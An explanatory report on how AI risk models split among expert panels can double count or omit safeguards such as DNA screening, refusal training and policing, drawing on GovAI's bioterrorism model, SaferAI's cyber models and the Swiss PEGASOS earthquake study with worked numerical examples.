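# Double counting and omission of safeguards in AI risk models built by several expert panels

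## What does it mean for a panel to credit a safeguard?

A quantitative AI risk model calculates a figure for some harm to which an AI system might contribute, such as the yearly chance that someone starts an epidemic with a chatbot's help. Such disasters are very rare or have never happened, so modellers cannot estimate the figure from past cases. Instead, they break the route to harm into steps, ask experts for the probability of each step, and multiply the probabilities. A node is a step or quantity that receives its own estimate. A panel is a group of experts from one specialism who estimate one or more nodes, and the integrator is the person or team who combines the panels' figures into one model. The end-to-end estimate is the final figure for the whole route.

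A safeguard is anything that lowers the chance that an attempt ends in harm, whoever runs it. Examples include an AI developer training its model to refuse dangerous requests, DNA suppliers screening their orders, and the ordinary work of police forces and health services. Suppose that virologists estimate one node and specialists in DNA supply estimate another. If both groups lower their numbers because suppliers screen orders, the integrator counts the effect of screening twice when multiplying the estimates, and the resulting risk estimate is too low. This is double counting. If each group assumes that the other will account for screening, neither lowers its numbers and the risk estimate is too high, which is omission. Neither error is visible in the end-to-end estimate.

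### Why modellers split a risk into nodes

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) defines risk modelling as laying out the causal steps from a hazard to a harm and estimating how likely and how bad the outcome is. How finely to divide these steps is a matter of judgement. The fullest discussion of this choice comes from SaferAI, a research organisation that builds such models. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) argues that experts answer broad questions less accurately because they have to weigh many considerations at once. Narrow questions are easier to answer and closer to what AI benchmarks (standard tests of an AI system's abilities) measure, and the answers show which step holds attackers back.

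The same paper acknowledges the drawbacks of splitting a broad question into narrow steps. An expert who answers the broad question can draw on a sense of how such attempts usually turn out, including by routes that nobody has written down, whereas a list of steps will miss some of those routes. Experts on different steps may also picture different attacks, so their combined estimates may not correspond to any attack that could happen. Double counting and omission are closely related problems that involve safeguards rather than methods of attack.

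A commenter on *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, a post about SaferAI's method, asked more or less why experts aren't simply asked to estimate the whole risk. Some surveys do this. In *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic at 0.3% at baseline, and 1.5% if AI models gained certain capabilities. A single estimate of the whole risk avoids mismatches between panels, but nobody else can tell which safeguards the expert counted, or how many times. It also gives little help to a policymaker who wants to know how much the risk would fall with better DNA screening.

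When a risk is broken into parts, it is natural to assign the parts to different people, because few have all the expertise needed. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), panels on biological risk need biosecurity experts who can translate test scores into real-world effects, biological-weapons experts who can judge whether a threat is realistic, and biodefence practitioners. Murray and colleagues also report that one model can take up to a month of part-time work from experts with a rare mix of knowledge. Other expert studies already divide work by knowledge, but they divide it by risk. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts over several rounds, participants rated only the risk domains they knew, out of 24, apart from a general question about their level of concern. Dividing the steps of one route among experts needs more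 care, because the integrator has to multiply their answers.

### Conditional probability

The figures at the nodes are conditional probabilities, written P(B | A), meaning the probability of B given that A has happened. The probability that both happen is P(A) × P(B | A). The same rule applies to longer routes, where each estimate is conditional on the attacker having got through every earlier step.

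Ignoring the fact that each step's probability depends on success at the earlier steps biases the estimate. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a report for the research organisation GovAI, illustrates this with a laboratory procedure that has 14 hard steps, each with a 3% error rate borrowed from surgery. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing all of them is 0.97^14, or about 65%. But a surgeon who has just done ten operations without an error is probably a good surgeon, so the eleventh is more likely to succeed than the first was, and 65% is too low. Similarly, a terrorist who can make a virus is likely to be unusually able or persistent, and so more likely than the average plotter to complete the next steps.

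A condition can also be too coarse. In SaferAI's cybersecurity models, each factor depends only on whether the previous step succeeded or failed, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) acknowledges that the models leave out anything in between. A burglar who enters quietly and one who trips the alarm on the way in have both succeeded at entry, but they face different odds afterwards.

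### What an estimate includes

Estimates also depend on the assumed state of the world, including its safeguards. Suppose a panel estimates the chance that a person obtains the materials. The answer is a safeguards-on estimate if the panel assumes that suppliers screen orders as they do today, and a safeguards-off estimate if it assumes they do no screening. Both terms must refer to a named safeguard, because an estimate can leave out screening and still account for the police.

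*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), a pilot study in cybersecurity, gives an example of a question that leaves safeguards out. It considers one step of an attack on a large company, developing and deploying malware, and splits the chance of success into two probabilities. The first is the chance that the criminals can access the AI model's capabilities, either by talking it out of its refusals (a "jailbreak") or by holding a copy of the model. The second is the chance that they succeed given that access. The experts estimated only the second, so refusals and access controls should not have affected their answers. Without AI the figure was 25%. The experts put it at 30–35% with the AI models of the time, and at 40–65% with a hypothetical model able to solve the hardest tasks in the benchmark. The researchers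 excluded two experts' answers because discussion afterwards confirmed that they had misread the question, even though it was a single two-hour workshop and the people who wrote the question were there to explain it.

Adding the safeguard back to an estimate of success given access means also counting the criminals whom the AI model turns away, because they can still write malware by hand. Say that success with access is 50% and that 30% of groups, an invented figure, get access. Criminals with no AI succeed 25% of the time, so the overall chance of success is 0.3 × 50% + 0.7 × 25%, or 32.5%. Multiplying only the chance of access by the chance of success with access gives 15%, which is lower than the chance with no AI at all. Baseline risk is the risk that would exist without the AI system in question, and uplift is the increase in an attacker's chance of success that comes from using it.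 Refusals affect uplift but not baseline risk.

A panel credits a safeguard when it lowers its estimate because of that safeguard. We write the credit as a factor, the estimate with the safeguard divided by the estimate without it. If a panel would estimate 0.8 without screening and estimates 0.4 with it, its credit for screening is 0.5. A credit of 1 means that the panel did not change its estimate.

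A panel credits a safeguard when it accounts for the safeguard's effect in its risk estimate. The safeguard's actual effect is given by its pass-through probability, q, which is the chance that an attempt gets past it. If q is 0.3, three attempts in ten get through, so a low q means a strong safeguard. Errors arise when the credit in the model doesn't match q.

### GovAI's model of lone-attacker bioterrorism

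Righetti's report contains one of the few published AI risk models detailed enough to show where safeguards enter the calculation. It covers "lone wolves" who engineer a virus to cause an epidemic, defined as one with more than 10,000 deaths. Lone wolves are individuals or groups of up to five who act without direction from a state or terrorist organisation. The model multiplies six factors to get expected deaths per year. Righetti estimates several of them separately for people with doctorates in laboratory biology, people with a bachelor's degree in a STEM subject, and everyone else with enough money.

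| Factor | What it covers | What it leaves out | Baseline value (doctorates / STEM bachelors / others) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actors | People with the relevant education and $10,000–$100,000 for equipment | Intent and laboratory skill | 150,000 / 20 million / 200 million |
| Laboratory success | Chance of making a known virus, given the equipment | Obstruction by the police; whether the strain could spread widely | 20% / 1% / 0.1% |
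| Operational success | Chance that someone able to do the laboratory work gets past DNA screening, sets up a working laboratory, avoids detection and disperses the virus | The laboratory work itself | 67% / 26–33% / 26–33% |
| Radicalisation | Chance per year that a person sets out to weaponise a virus and works at it for at least a month | Whether the attempt would succeed | 0.3 / 0.03 / 0.01 per million |
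| Escalation | Chance that a released virus kills at least 10,000 people despite measures such as quarantine | Everything up to release | 20% for all |
| Deaths | Deaths once an epidemic has taken off | Illness and economic loss | 2.5 million |

For people with doctorates, 150,000 × 0.20 × 0.67 leaves about 20,000 who could do it. At 0.3 attacks per million people a year, that gives 0.006 attacks a year. A fifth of those escalate, which gives 0.12% a year. The two larger groups together add roughly 0.04%. Righetti's simulation, which uses ranges instead of single values, gives a total of 0.15% a year, with a 90% interval from 0.02% to 1.4%. That corresponds to about 2,000 expected deaths a year.

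Righetti then supposes that AI improves as a laboratory coach, so that 11% of people with STEM bachelor's degrees can make an influenza virus, up from 1%, and as an operations coach that helps them draw up a satisfactory plan of attack. He doubles the laboratory success rate of people with doctorates to 40%. He also doubles radicalisation in the two less expert groups, assuming that more people try when they expect to succeed. He leaves operational success unchanged because he assumes that the AI's help is roughly offset by the allowance he had already made for the ability of people who get that far. The number of capable people rises from 89,000 to 981,000, and the annual chance of an epidemic rises to about 1.0% (1.05% in the tables, with an interval from 0.15% to about 13%).

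The headline result of 1.0% accounts for some safeguards and leaves out others. It includes DNA screening and police detection as they operate today, because the definition of operational success names both. The definition of laboratory success excludes police detection, so Righetti correctly credits it only at the operational node. He includes public health measures at escalation. He leaves out additional safeguards by AI developers and labels the figure "pre-mitigation" so that decision-makers can judge what those safeguards would be worth. An analyst who multiplied the 1.0% by a pass-through probability for existing DNA screening would count the screening twice.

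The results tables mislabel the operational factor as "% would still be caught or otherwise stopped". In both the definition and the arithmetic, it is the share who succeed. An integrator who trusted the label would read a 67% chance of getting through as a 67% chance of failure. The factor's value for the two less expert groups is also inconsistent, at 33% in the summary table and 26% in the body of the report.

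### An invented example

The GovAI model mixes its safeguards into broad factors, which suits its purpose but makes it hard to track where each safeguard is counted. The smaller example below uses invented numbers and covers only the AI-assisted route. It excludes people who carry on without the AI after it refuses them, because they belong to the baseline risk.

Suppose 2 people a year set out to cause an epidemic with the help of an AI system, and five steps follow. The probability of success at each step is conditional on success at the steps before it.

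| Node | Panel that might answer | Safeguards-off estimate | Safeguard credited | Estimate with that credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would-be attackers per year | Terrorism researchers | 2 | none | 2 |
| Useful help from the AI | AI evaluators | 0.5 | Refusal training, q = 0.3 | 0.15 |
| Materials | DNA-supply specialists | 0.8 | Screening, q = 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Laboratory work | Virologists | 0.1 | none | 0.1 |
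| Release | Counter-terrorism officers | 0.9 | Policing, q = 0.4 | 0.36 |
| Escalation | Epidemiologists | 0.2 | none | 0.2 |

With no safeguards, the product is 2 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.0144 epidemics a year, or about one every 70 years. With each safeguard counted once, it is 0.0144 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.000864, or one in nearly 1,200 years. (These are expected numbers of epidemics, but when they are this small, they almost equal the chance of at least one epidemic in a year.) Policing is in the release row only for convenience. The police might catch somebody much earlier, but moving the credit to another row would not change the product.

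This account makes two simplifications. First, real models use ranges rather than single values. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), for example, favours a full probability distribution at every node to guard against false precision. Second, each q has to be conditional in the same way as the steps. If the people who evade DNA screening are the careful ones, they will also evade the police more often, so the 0.4 for policing should describe them rather than the average plotter.

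### The accounting rule

The example suggests a simple test. Take one safeguard and multiply together the credits that the panels give it at all the nodes. The product should equal its pass-through probability:

c₁ × c₂ × … × cₙ = q

In the table, screening gets a credit of 0.5 at materials and 1 everywhere else, so the product is 0.5 and the rule holds. If the virologists also halve their 0.1, because they picture an amateur struggling with whatever DNA the screeners let through, screening is credited in full twice. The product is then q squared, or 0.25, and the end-to-end estimate is half what it should be. If instead the DNA-supply specialists leave screening to another panel and no panel accounts for it, every credit is 1, so the product is 1 and the estimate omits the safeguard.

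The rule allows credit at two nodes as long as the total is correct. Credits of 0.8 and 0.625 also multiply to 0.5, and they would be right for a screening system that worked partly at one step and partly at another.

The rule is hard to apply because panels report estimates and rarely say how much credit they gave a safeguard. A figure of 0.1 from the virologists might be their estimate for the laboratory work without considering screening, or it might be an estimate of 0.2 that they halved to account for screening. To tell which, the integrator has to ask for the safeguards-off estimate.

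### How far published AI models use separate panels

As of October 2026, no published AI risk model was known to give separate steps to separate panels, though governments or AI companies may hold unpublished ones that do. Righetti made the central estimates of the GovAI model himself, and six subject experts and five "superforecasters" (people with strong records in forecasting competitions) then reviewed them. Each of the eleven read a draft of his reasoning and then estimated every factor. Their medians were similar but somewhat lower, at 0.1% a year at baseline and 0.6% with the AI capabilities. SaferAI uses one group of experts for all the estimates in a model. For its baseline cybersecurity models, it sent reviewers a finished draft, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* acknowledges that this may pull their numbers towards those in the draft.

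There is no direct measurement of how often panels double count or omit safeguards in AI risk models, but there are some reasons to expect trouble if more models are built by several panels. Touzet and colleagues complain that published work on quantifying AI risk tends to neglect the dependencies between the probabilities of different events, and a safeguard that acts at two nodes creates such a dependency. To prevent double counting, Murray and colleagues advise modellers to avoid any node that can fail only in ways an earlier node already covers. This rule helps with the layout of the model, but it cannot stop two panels with distinct nodes from both crediting the same safeguard.

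The malware study comes closest to a handover between panels. Professional forecasters in a separate project supplied its 25% baseline, and the cybersecurity experts then judged how far AI would raise it. The two groups' answers can be validly combined only if both had the same corporate defences in mind.

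## How does dividing a model among panels make a safeguard count twice or not at all?

Someone who builds a whole model alone can remember, at the fifth node, that the second node already accounted for DNA screening. A panel that works on a single node can't do this, so it has to work out from the wording of its question which safeguards to include. The data it relies on may also already reflect some of them. The numbers in the examples below are invented unless a source is named.

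### Routes to double counting

A safeguard can count twice when two nodes overlap. Suppose one panel estimates the chance that an attacker acquires the necessary DNA, and another estimates the chance that the attacker produces the virus starting from nothing. Somebody who starts from nothing also has to buy DNA, so both panels have good reason to allow for screening. The error lies in how the two nodes are defined, not in how either panel answered its question, and only the integrator sees both definitions side by side.

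Cybersecurity models are prone to this kind of overlap. SaferAI builds its nine models on MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' techniques into "tactics", such as gaining entry to a network or stealing passwords. Each tactic in an attack gets its own probability of success. One tactic is defence evasion, which means hiding from security software or disabling it. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* compares AI's uplift across 14 tactics, the full number in the catalogue at the time, so at least some of the models must treat defence evasion as a separate step. But attackers also risk detection during most other steps. An intruder who moves from one computer to the next may set off an alarm, and an expert who estimates how often that move succeeds will probably allow for the alarm.

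If the evasion node covers the same alarms as the other nodes, the model counts them twice. It counts them once if the other nodes are defined for an undetected attacker, or if the evasion node covers only specific acts such as switching off antivirus software. A separate evasion step is therefore a reason to check the definitions, not proof of double counting. In SaferAI's models, the same experts can see both questions and adjust for any overlap, which separate panels for evasion and for movement through the network could not do.

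Historical rates can also already include the effect of a safeguard. Epidemiologists who want the chance that a released virus escalates might look at 100 past outbreaks, find that 20 of them killed more than 10,000 people, and answer 20%. Health services traced contacts and isolated patients in those outbreaks, so the 20% already reflects those measures. If a panel of public health officials then contributes a factor of 0.5 for quarantine and contact tracing, the integrator will calculate 10% and count the measures twice. Counts of past terrorist attacks also reflect safeguards, because they leave out the plots that police stopped. So do the threat-intelligence data and case histories behind SaferAI's baselines, because the companies in those records had firewalls and security staff.

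A similar problem arises when researchers run a trial with the safeguard switched on. Suppose a company sends its staff 1,000 fake phishing emails to see how many people click. The spam filter removes 900, and 20 of the 100 people who receive one click on it. The success rate is 2% per email sent and 20% per email received. A panel that reports 2% has already included the filter's effect. If another panel estimates that 10% of emails get past the filter, and the integrator multiplies 2% by 10%, the result is 0.2%, a tenth of the true rate. The same ambiguity affects trials of AI assistance, which researchers can run with the model's refusals on or off.

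Even without data, experts are likely to picture the world as they know it unless the question tells them not to. A small change in wording can cause confusion. The full definition of Righetti's escalation factor allows for measures such as quarantine, but the summary table shortens it to the percentage of attacks that "take off" into an epidemic, without mentioning public health measures. An epidemiologist who saw only the short version could imagine a virus spreading through a population that does nothing to stop it, or through one with hospitals, quarantine and vaccines.

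This difference matters when someone combines the answer with the rest of the model. If the expert assumed a population with public health measures, adding a separate factor for those measures would count them twice. If the expert assumed a population without them and nobody adds such a factor, the model omits them. If panel members interpret the question differently, their answers will spread out, and the integrator may mistake the spread for disagreement about the virus.

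Finally, double counting can happen after the panels have finished, when a company or government multiplies the end-to-end estimate by a factor for "mitigations", some of which the panels had already credited. Labels such as "pre-mitigation" make this mistake easy, because Righetti uses that label for a figure that already includes the effect of today's DNA screening. His scenario includes an AI system that helps plotters get round screening, so an extra factor based on a pass-through probability measured on people without such help would also overstate how well screening works.

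### Routes to omission

A safeguard can be omitted when each panel reasonably assumes that another has accounted for it. In a model of hackers stealing from banks, for example, one panel might estimate the chance that intruders gain control of a bank's payment system, and another the loss once they have sent a transfer. Banks can sometimes recall a fraudulent transfer if they notice it quickly. The first panel regards recalls as part of the loss estimate, and the second takes "once they have sent a transfer" to mean that the money has gone, so neither panel includes them.

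To avoid double counting, an integrator might ask every panel for a safeguards-off estimate, but must then apply the effect of each safeguard afterwards. In the invented bioterrorism model of the previous section, the safeguards-off product was 0.0144 epidemics a year and the correct figure was 0.000864, so an integrator who forgot this step would overstate the risk nearly seventeenfold. The answers in SaferAI's malware study assume access to the AI model, so quoting them as the overall chance of success would be the same mistake.

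Some safeguards fall outside every panel's expertise. A dealer in second-hand laboratory equipment may ask buyers who they are, and a landlord may wonder why a tenant needs an industrial freezer. Virologists, DNA suppliers and AI evaluators have no reason to know how often this stops anyone. Counter-terrorism officers might know, but only about the cases that reached them. If the integrator defines the model's nodes first and then recruits a panel for each, a safeguard missed at the start is unlikely to come up later, because the people who could have raised it aren't on any panel.

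A model meant for reuse may also omit a safeguard that appears after the experts have given their answers. Murray and colleagues link the experts' estimates to AI benchmark scores so that later users can update a model more easily when AI improves. In the cybersecurity models, the scores come from two sets of hacking tasks, Cybench and BountyBench. But a new defence does not change an AI system's benchmark score. If companies adopted a better way of detecting intruders next year, the estimated risk would keep rising with the scores, and the model would omit the defence until somebody revised the affected nodes by hand.

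Both kinds of error can occur in one model and partly cancel out. If the panels in the bioterrorism example credit DNA screening (q = 0.5) twice and leave out policing (q = 0.4), the result is 0.0144 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.00108 epidemics a year, only 25% above the correct figure. An integrator who compared it with an outside estimate would find nothing wrong. The model would still be a bad guide to where to spend money, because it would overstate the effect of screening and show no benefit from policing.

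### When members of a panel disagree

In these examples, all members of a panel make the same choice. In practice, some experts on a panel may credit a safeguard while others leave it out, and the size of the error then depends on how the integrator averages their answers.

Suppose a safeguard cuts risk to a tenth of its original level (q = 0.1), and separate panels estimate two nodes in the model. The experts on each panel agree about everything except the safeguard. Half credit it in full and report a tenth of their safeguards-off estimate, while the other half give it no credit. Taking the arithmetic mean on each panel multiplies the safeguards-off estimate by (1 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.55. Across both nodes, the model therefore multiplies the risk by 0.55 × 0.55, or about 0.30. The correct factor is 0.1, so the estimated risk is about three times too high, even though half the experts at each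 node gave the safeguard full credit.

If the experts' credits are instead combined with the geometric mean, which for two numbers is the square root of their product, each panel's average credit is √(1 × 0.1), or about 0.32, and the product across the two nodes is exactly 0.1. This total is right only because the shares of experts who credited the safeguard on each panel, f₁ and f₂, add up to 100%. In general, the total credit is q^(f₁ + f₂), which equals q only when f₁ + f₂ = 1. The table shows what happens when both panels have the same share.

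| Share of each panel crediting the safeguard | Total credit, arithmetic mean | Total credit, geometric mean | Correct total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 25% | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.1 |
| 50% | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.1 |
| 75% | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.1 |
| All | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.1 |

At 75%, the arithmetic mean is almost right and the geometric mean understates the risk by a factor of three. Neither method corrects the underlying problem, and an integrator who doesn't know the shares can't tell which will be more accurate.

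Medians, which Righetti used to summarise his reviewers' answers, change more abruptly. If most members of both panels credit the safeguard, it counts twice, and if most members of both leave it out, it doesn't count at all. The total is right when a majority credits it on exactly one panel. On a panel of eleven split six to five, one person who reads the question differently can change that panel's credit from 0.1 to 1.

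A correct total can still lead to errors later if the credits are in the wrong places. Suppose the safeguards-off estimate at the first node is 0.8, and geometric averaging has reduced it to about 0.25. A policymaker asks what would happen if the safeguard disappeared. The integrator believes the first node contains all the credit, divides 0.25 by 0.1, and gets a probability of 2.5, which is impossible and so reveals the error. With a safeguards-off estimate of 0.2, the same calculation gives 0.63, which looks plausible but is more than three times too high.

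When the same experts estimate every node, the integrator can combine each expert's estimates before averaging across experts. SaferAI's cybersecurity models do this by simulating the whole attack from one expert's estimates at a time and then pooling the results. If half of the experts credit the safeguard only at the first node and the other half only at the second, each expert's product contains a credit of 0.1, so the pooled average does too. Averaging each node separately and then multiplying would instead give a total credit of 0.30. Separate panels force the integrator to use this second method, because no expert has estimated both nodes. The advantage of using the same experts depends on each expert being consistent, and an expert who credits the safeguard at both nodes will double count it under either arrangement.

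### The PEGASOS earthquake study

The best documented case of double counting between panels is PEGASOS, an earthquake study in which the panels double counted a source of uncertainty. The project's aim was to estimate how often shaking of a given strength would strike each of Switzerland's four nuclear power plant sites. It ran from 2000 to 2004 under Nagra, the Swiss cooperative for radioactive waste disposal, and followed the most demanding level of an American procedure for using experts in earthquake studies.

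Three groups of experts contributed to the model. Four teams estimated where earthquakes would start, how often and how large. Five ground-motion experts estimated how strongly rock would shake at a given distance from an earthquake of a given size. Four site-response experts estimated how far the soil under each plant would amplify or weaken that shaking. Their assessments fill a separate volume of Nagra's *Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis for Swiss Nuclear Power Plant Sites* (2004). The three groups worked in parallel, which made some issues at the boundaries between their work difficult to deal with, according to Renault's *PEGASOS Refinement Project* (2011).

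The overlap concerned differences between sites. Ground-motion experts use equations that predict shaking from an earthquake's size, its distance, a rough measure of ground stiffness and a few other facts. Recordings scatter around the prediction, and the standard deviation of that scatter is called sigma. Researchers estimate sigma from recordings at many sites. Two sites with the same stiffness rating can shake differently in every earthquake because of what lies beneath them, so part of the scatter comes from differences between sites. But a power plant stays on one site, and the site-response experts were already estimating how its soil behaves, with their own allowance for uncertainty, so site differences entered the calculation twice.

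Rodriguez-Marek, Rathje and colleagues (2014), in *Application of Single-Station Sigma and Site-Response Characterization in a Probabilistic Seismic-Hazard Analysis*, a study of a proposed nuclear site in South Africa, set out the algebra. The usual sigma has three parts:

σ² = τ² + φₛₛ² + φₛ₂ₛ²

Here τ measures variation between earthquakes, φₛₛ the variation that remains at a single site, and φₛ₂ₛ the differences between sites. Double counting occurs if the modeller leaves φₛ₂ₛ in sigma and also adds a separate uncertainty for the site's behaviour.

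Suppose, as an invented example, that each of the three parts is 0.4 on the logarithmic scale that seismologists use. Counted once each, they combine to √0.48, or 0.69. If the site-response experts add a further 0.4 for the same differences between sites, the total rises to √0.64, or 0.80. This small increase matters because nuclear safety depends on rare, extreme shaking. With the correct total, the chance that an earthquake shakes the site at least eight times as hard as the median prediction is about 0.13%. With the double count it is 0.47%, three and a half times as high.

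This error makes the risk look too high, whereas double counting a safeguard makes it look too low. Both errors arise because one panel's data already contained something that another panel estimated separately.

The Swiss regulator's review team accepted that PEGASOS had met the requirements for its method, but listed four matters that the project had not explicitly addressed and that might affect the results. These included how the ground-motion and site-response assessments fitted together, and the interfaces among all three sets of experts. The plant owners had a different complaint. They had taken little part in the workshops and were surprised at how far the estimated hazard had risen since earlier studies. They proposed cutting the estimated ground motions by 20%, which the regulator allowed temporarily while it waited for a follow-up study.

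That study, the PEGASOS Refinement Project, ran from 2008 to 2013. *Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis for Swiss Nuclear Power Plant Sites* (Renault, Abrahamson and colleagues, 2013) describes the repair, which uses a quantity called single-station sigma. Researchers take places that have recorded many earthquakes and calculate how far each place's shaking differs on average from the prediction. They subtract that average from each recording there and measure the remaining scatter. This removes φₛ₂ₛ from the ground-motion side. The site-response experts must then include all the uncertainty about how a particular plant's soil behaves on average, or the model will omit it.

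The idea existed when the project began, but nobody had a well-developed version based on global data, so the project paid for much of the research. *Toward New Single-Station Sigma Models*, which grew out of this work, reports values for more than 600 stations in seven places, from California to Taiwan and France. These values were lower on average than the usual sigma. AI risk modellers have no comparable set of repeated attacks from which to measure how much of a panel's estimate is due to a safeguard.

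Avoiding a double count could also have created an omission. Soil doesn't amplify every earthquake by the same amount, and that variation remained in single-station sigma, so the site-response experts left it out of their own figures. But the recordings came mostly from moderate shaking, and soil behaves differently when the shaking is violent. For strong shaking, the site-response experts added back any extra variation that the recordings could not have captured. If they had left the whole subject to the ground-motion experts, the model would have omitted this extra variation.

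Another overlap in the same project is closer to double counting a safeguard, because it involved something that reduces shaking. Rock absorbs part of the energy of earthquake waves that pass through it, an effect called damping. At the Gösgen plant, the site-response experts considered one soil profile 28 metres deep and another 560 metres deep. The ground-motion experts' figures already included damping in the rock between those depths. If the site-response experts had included it as well, the model would have counted that damping twice and underestimated the shaking. A second set of ground-motion estimates without the deep damping could have prevented this, but the experts chose the simpler option of setting damping in the deep layer to zero on the site-response side, so that only the ground-motion panel counted it.

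The deep profile still counted some amplification from the lower layer twice. Renault and colleagues describe this as slightly conservative, meaning that it errs towards a higher hazard. The panels also had to keep coordinating after they agreed on the boundary between their work. In 2012 the ground-motion experts revised their damping figures, so analysts had to repeat some of the site-response calculations. The project held six workshops on the interfaces between groups, in addition to the groups' own meetings.

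The size of the double count can't be inferred from the change in estimated hazard between the two studies, because single-station sigma was one of many changes. At the Beznau plant, the original project's 5th and 95th percentile estimates of the yearly chance of shaking above 0.2 g (a fifth of the acceleration due to gravity) on rock differed by a factor of 500. In the refinement project they differed by a factor of 40, and the mean estimate was also lower. Renault and colleagues attribute the lower mean to new models of both earthquake sources and ground motion, and the narrower range on rock to ground-motion equations better suited to Switzerland. A revised earthquake catalogue alone lowered the Beznau rock hazard by 12% to 41%, depending on the source team, at the level of shaking expected about once in 10,000 years.

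Rodriguez-Marek and colleagues expect almost no net change in the mean hazard when modellers use single-station sigma, which means taking site differences out of sigma and carrying them as a separate uncertainty. The increase in that uncertainty offsets the reduction in sigma. The mean should fall only if the earlier model had counted site differences in both places, or if measurements at the site leave less uncertainty than the general data implied.

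The Swiss nuclear regulator, ENSI, reviewed the finished work in *PEGASOS*. It judged the refinements to ground motion and site response well-founded, but found that the project had not investigated the earthquake sources, the third panel's subject, in enough detail. The repair between the other two panels therefore passed review.

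## When is it correct to credit one safeguard at several steps?

When a safeguard can act at several steps of the same attempt, the panels estimating those steps are each right to lower their estimates. Suppose a bank's fraud team checks people when they open an account, when they first transfer a large sum, and when they withdraw cash. Of 1,000 fraudsters, 600 get past the first check, 450 of those get past the second, and 360 get past the third. The credits at the three steps are 600/1,000, 450/600 and 360/450, or 0.6, 0.75 and 0.8. Their product, 0.36, is the share of fraudsters who get past all three checks. The police are a similar case, because they may notice a plot at several stages.

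These credits are correct because each one describes only the people who passed the earlier checks. If S₁ means that a fraudster gets past the first check, and so on, the chain rule of probability gives:

P(S₁ and S₂ and S₃) = P(S₁) × P(S₂ | S₁) × P(S₃ | S₁ and S₂)

The rule always holds, even if people who pass one check are more likely to pass the next. A panel introduces an error when it supplies P(S₃), the chance that any fraudster passes the third check, instead of P(S₃ | S₁ and S₂), the chance that a fraudster who has passed the first two checks also passes the third.

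Suppose the withdrawal panel finds an old trial in which the bank tested the withdrawal check on 1,000 unscreened fraudsters, and half got through. That figure is accurate for the trial, but many of those who failed were careless, and the earlier checks would have caught them anyway. Using the trial's figure gives 0.6 × 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.225 instead of 0.36, so the model understates the risk by more than a third.

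The wording of a question can cause the same mistake. The answer to "What share of fraudsters would get past the withdrawal check?" is P(S₃). To get the conditional probability, the integrator has to ask about fraudsters who have already opened an account and moved money through it. A panel that works only on withdrawals may not know that the bank already ran two checks.

### Two kinds of attacker

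An invented example shows how large the error can be. In it, 1,000 attackers each face two checks. Of these, 200 are skilled and pass each check with probability 0.9, while the other 800 pass each with probability 0.1. For any given attacker, the results of the two checks are independent.

| | Skilled | Unskilled | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
| Past the first check | 180 | 80 | 260 |
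| Past both checks | 162 | 8 | 170 |

Either check, used alone, lets through 26% of attackers. If two panels each report 0.26 and the integrator multiplies the two figures, the estimated share of attackers who pass both checks is 0.068. The true share is 0.17, two and a half times as high. The second panel should have reported the share of attackers who pass the second check after passing the first, which is 0.17/0.26, or 0.65. The second check works as well as the first, but skilled attackers make up 69% of those who reach it, compared with 20% of those who set out.

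The same thing happens if the second step is a task instead of a safeguard. Suppose it is laboratory work, at which the two groups succeed with the same probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Without the first check, 26% of attackers would succeed in the laboratory. With it, 65% of those who pass it succeed. The check's credit is therefore 0.26 at its own node and 2.5 at the laboratory node, where it raises the estimate. The product is 0.65. The check stops 74% of attackers but lowers the risk by only 35%, because most of the people it stops would have failed in the laboratory anyway.

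This matters when a policymaker asks what would happen without the check. An integrator who divides the final 0.17 by 0.26 gets 0.65. The right answer is 0.26, because without the check the unskilled attackers also reach the laboratory, and most of them fail there.

A conditional estimate can also go out of date when something changes earlier in the model. If a new tool raises the unskilled attackers' chance at the first check from 0.1 to 0.5, 580 people get through. Fewer than a third of them are skilled, so the pass rate at the second step falls from 65% to 35%. An integrator who updates only the first node will put the chance of passing both steps at 0.58 × 0.65, or 0.38, when the correct figure is 0.20. Uplift from AI at one step is therefore a reason to ask the panels on later steps for new estimates, even if AI gives no help with those steps.

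### How GovAI adjusted for earlier success

This problem arose at the operational node of Righetti's bioterrorism model for GovAI, because anyone who reaches that node has already succeeded in the laboratory. Several experts and superforecasters who read an early draft pointed out that laboratory and operational success are probably strongly correlated.

Most of Righetti's evidence covered a broader population than novices who would succeed in the laboratory. One calculation used a standard method for estimating human error to give each of four operational challenges a 30% chance of failure, then multiplied the chances of success to get about 25%. This treats the four challenges as independent, so it repeats the problem on a smaller scale. A database of attempts to acquire chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons contained 48 by individuals seeking biological agents, of which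 10 succeeded. From evidence like this, Righetti estimated operational success for novices in general at about 20%, with a range of 10% to 60%. He wrote that he then raised the estimate to 50% for novices who would also succeed in the laboratory.

The increase is a judgement. He left out a formal correlation parameter to keep the model transparent and easy to amend, and to avoid what he calls a "multiple-stage fallacy", in which an analyst multiplies many pessimistic guesses and gets a figure far too low. He notes that no increase would be justified if people succeed in the laboratory mostly through luck, because success there would not be evidence of ability, and the conditional and unconditional figures would be about the same.

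One of Righetti's sources shows how easily an unconditional figure can enter a model. A survey asked how likely it was that people with STEM bachelor's degrees could acquire the DNA for a dangerous virus, and the median expert thought that only 10% might succeed even where the law did not require suppliers to screen orders. Righetti noticed that the question was about any such graduate and treated the answer as a lower bound. An integrator who received only the 10% from a separate panel would have had no reason to treat it that way.

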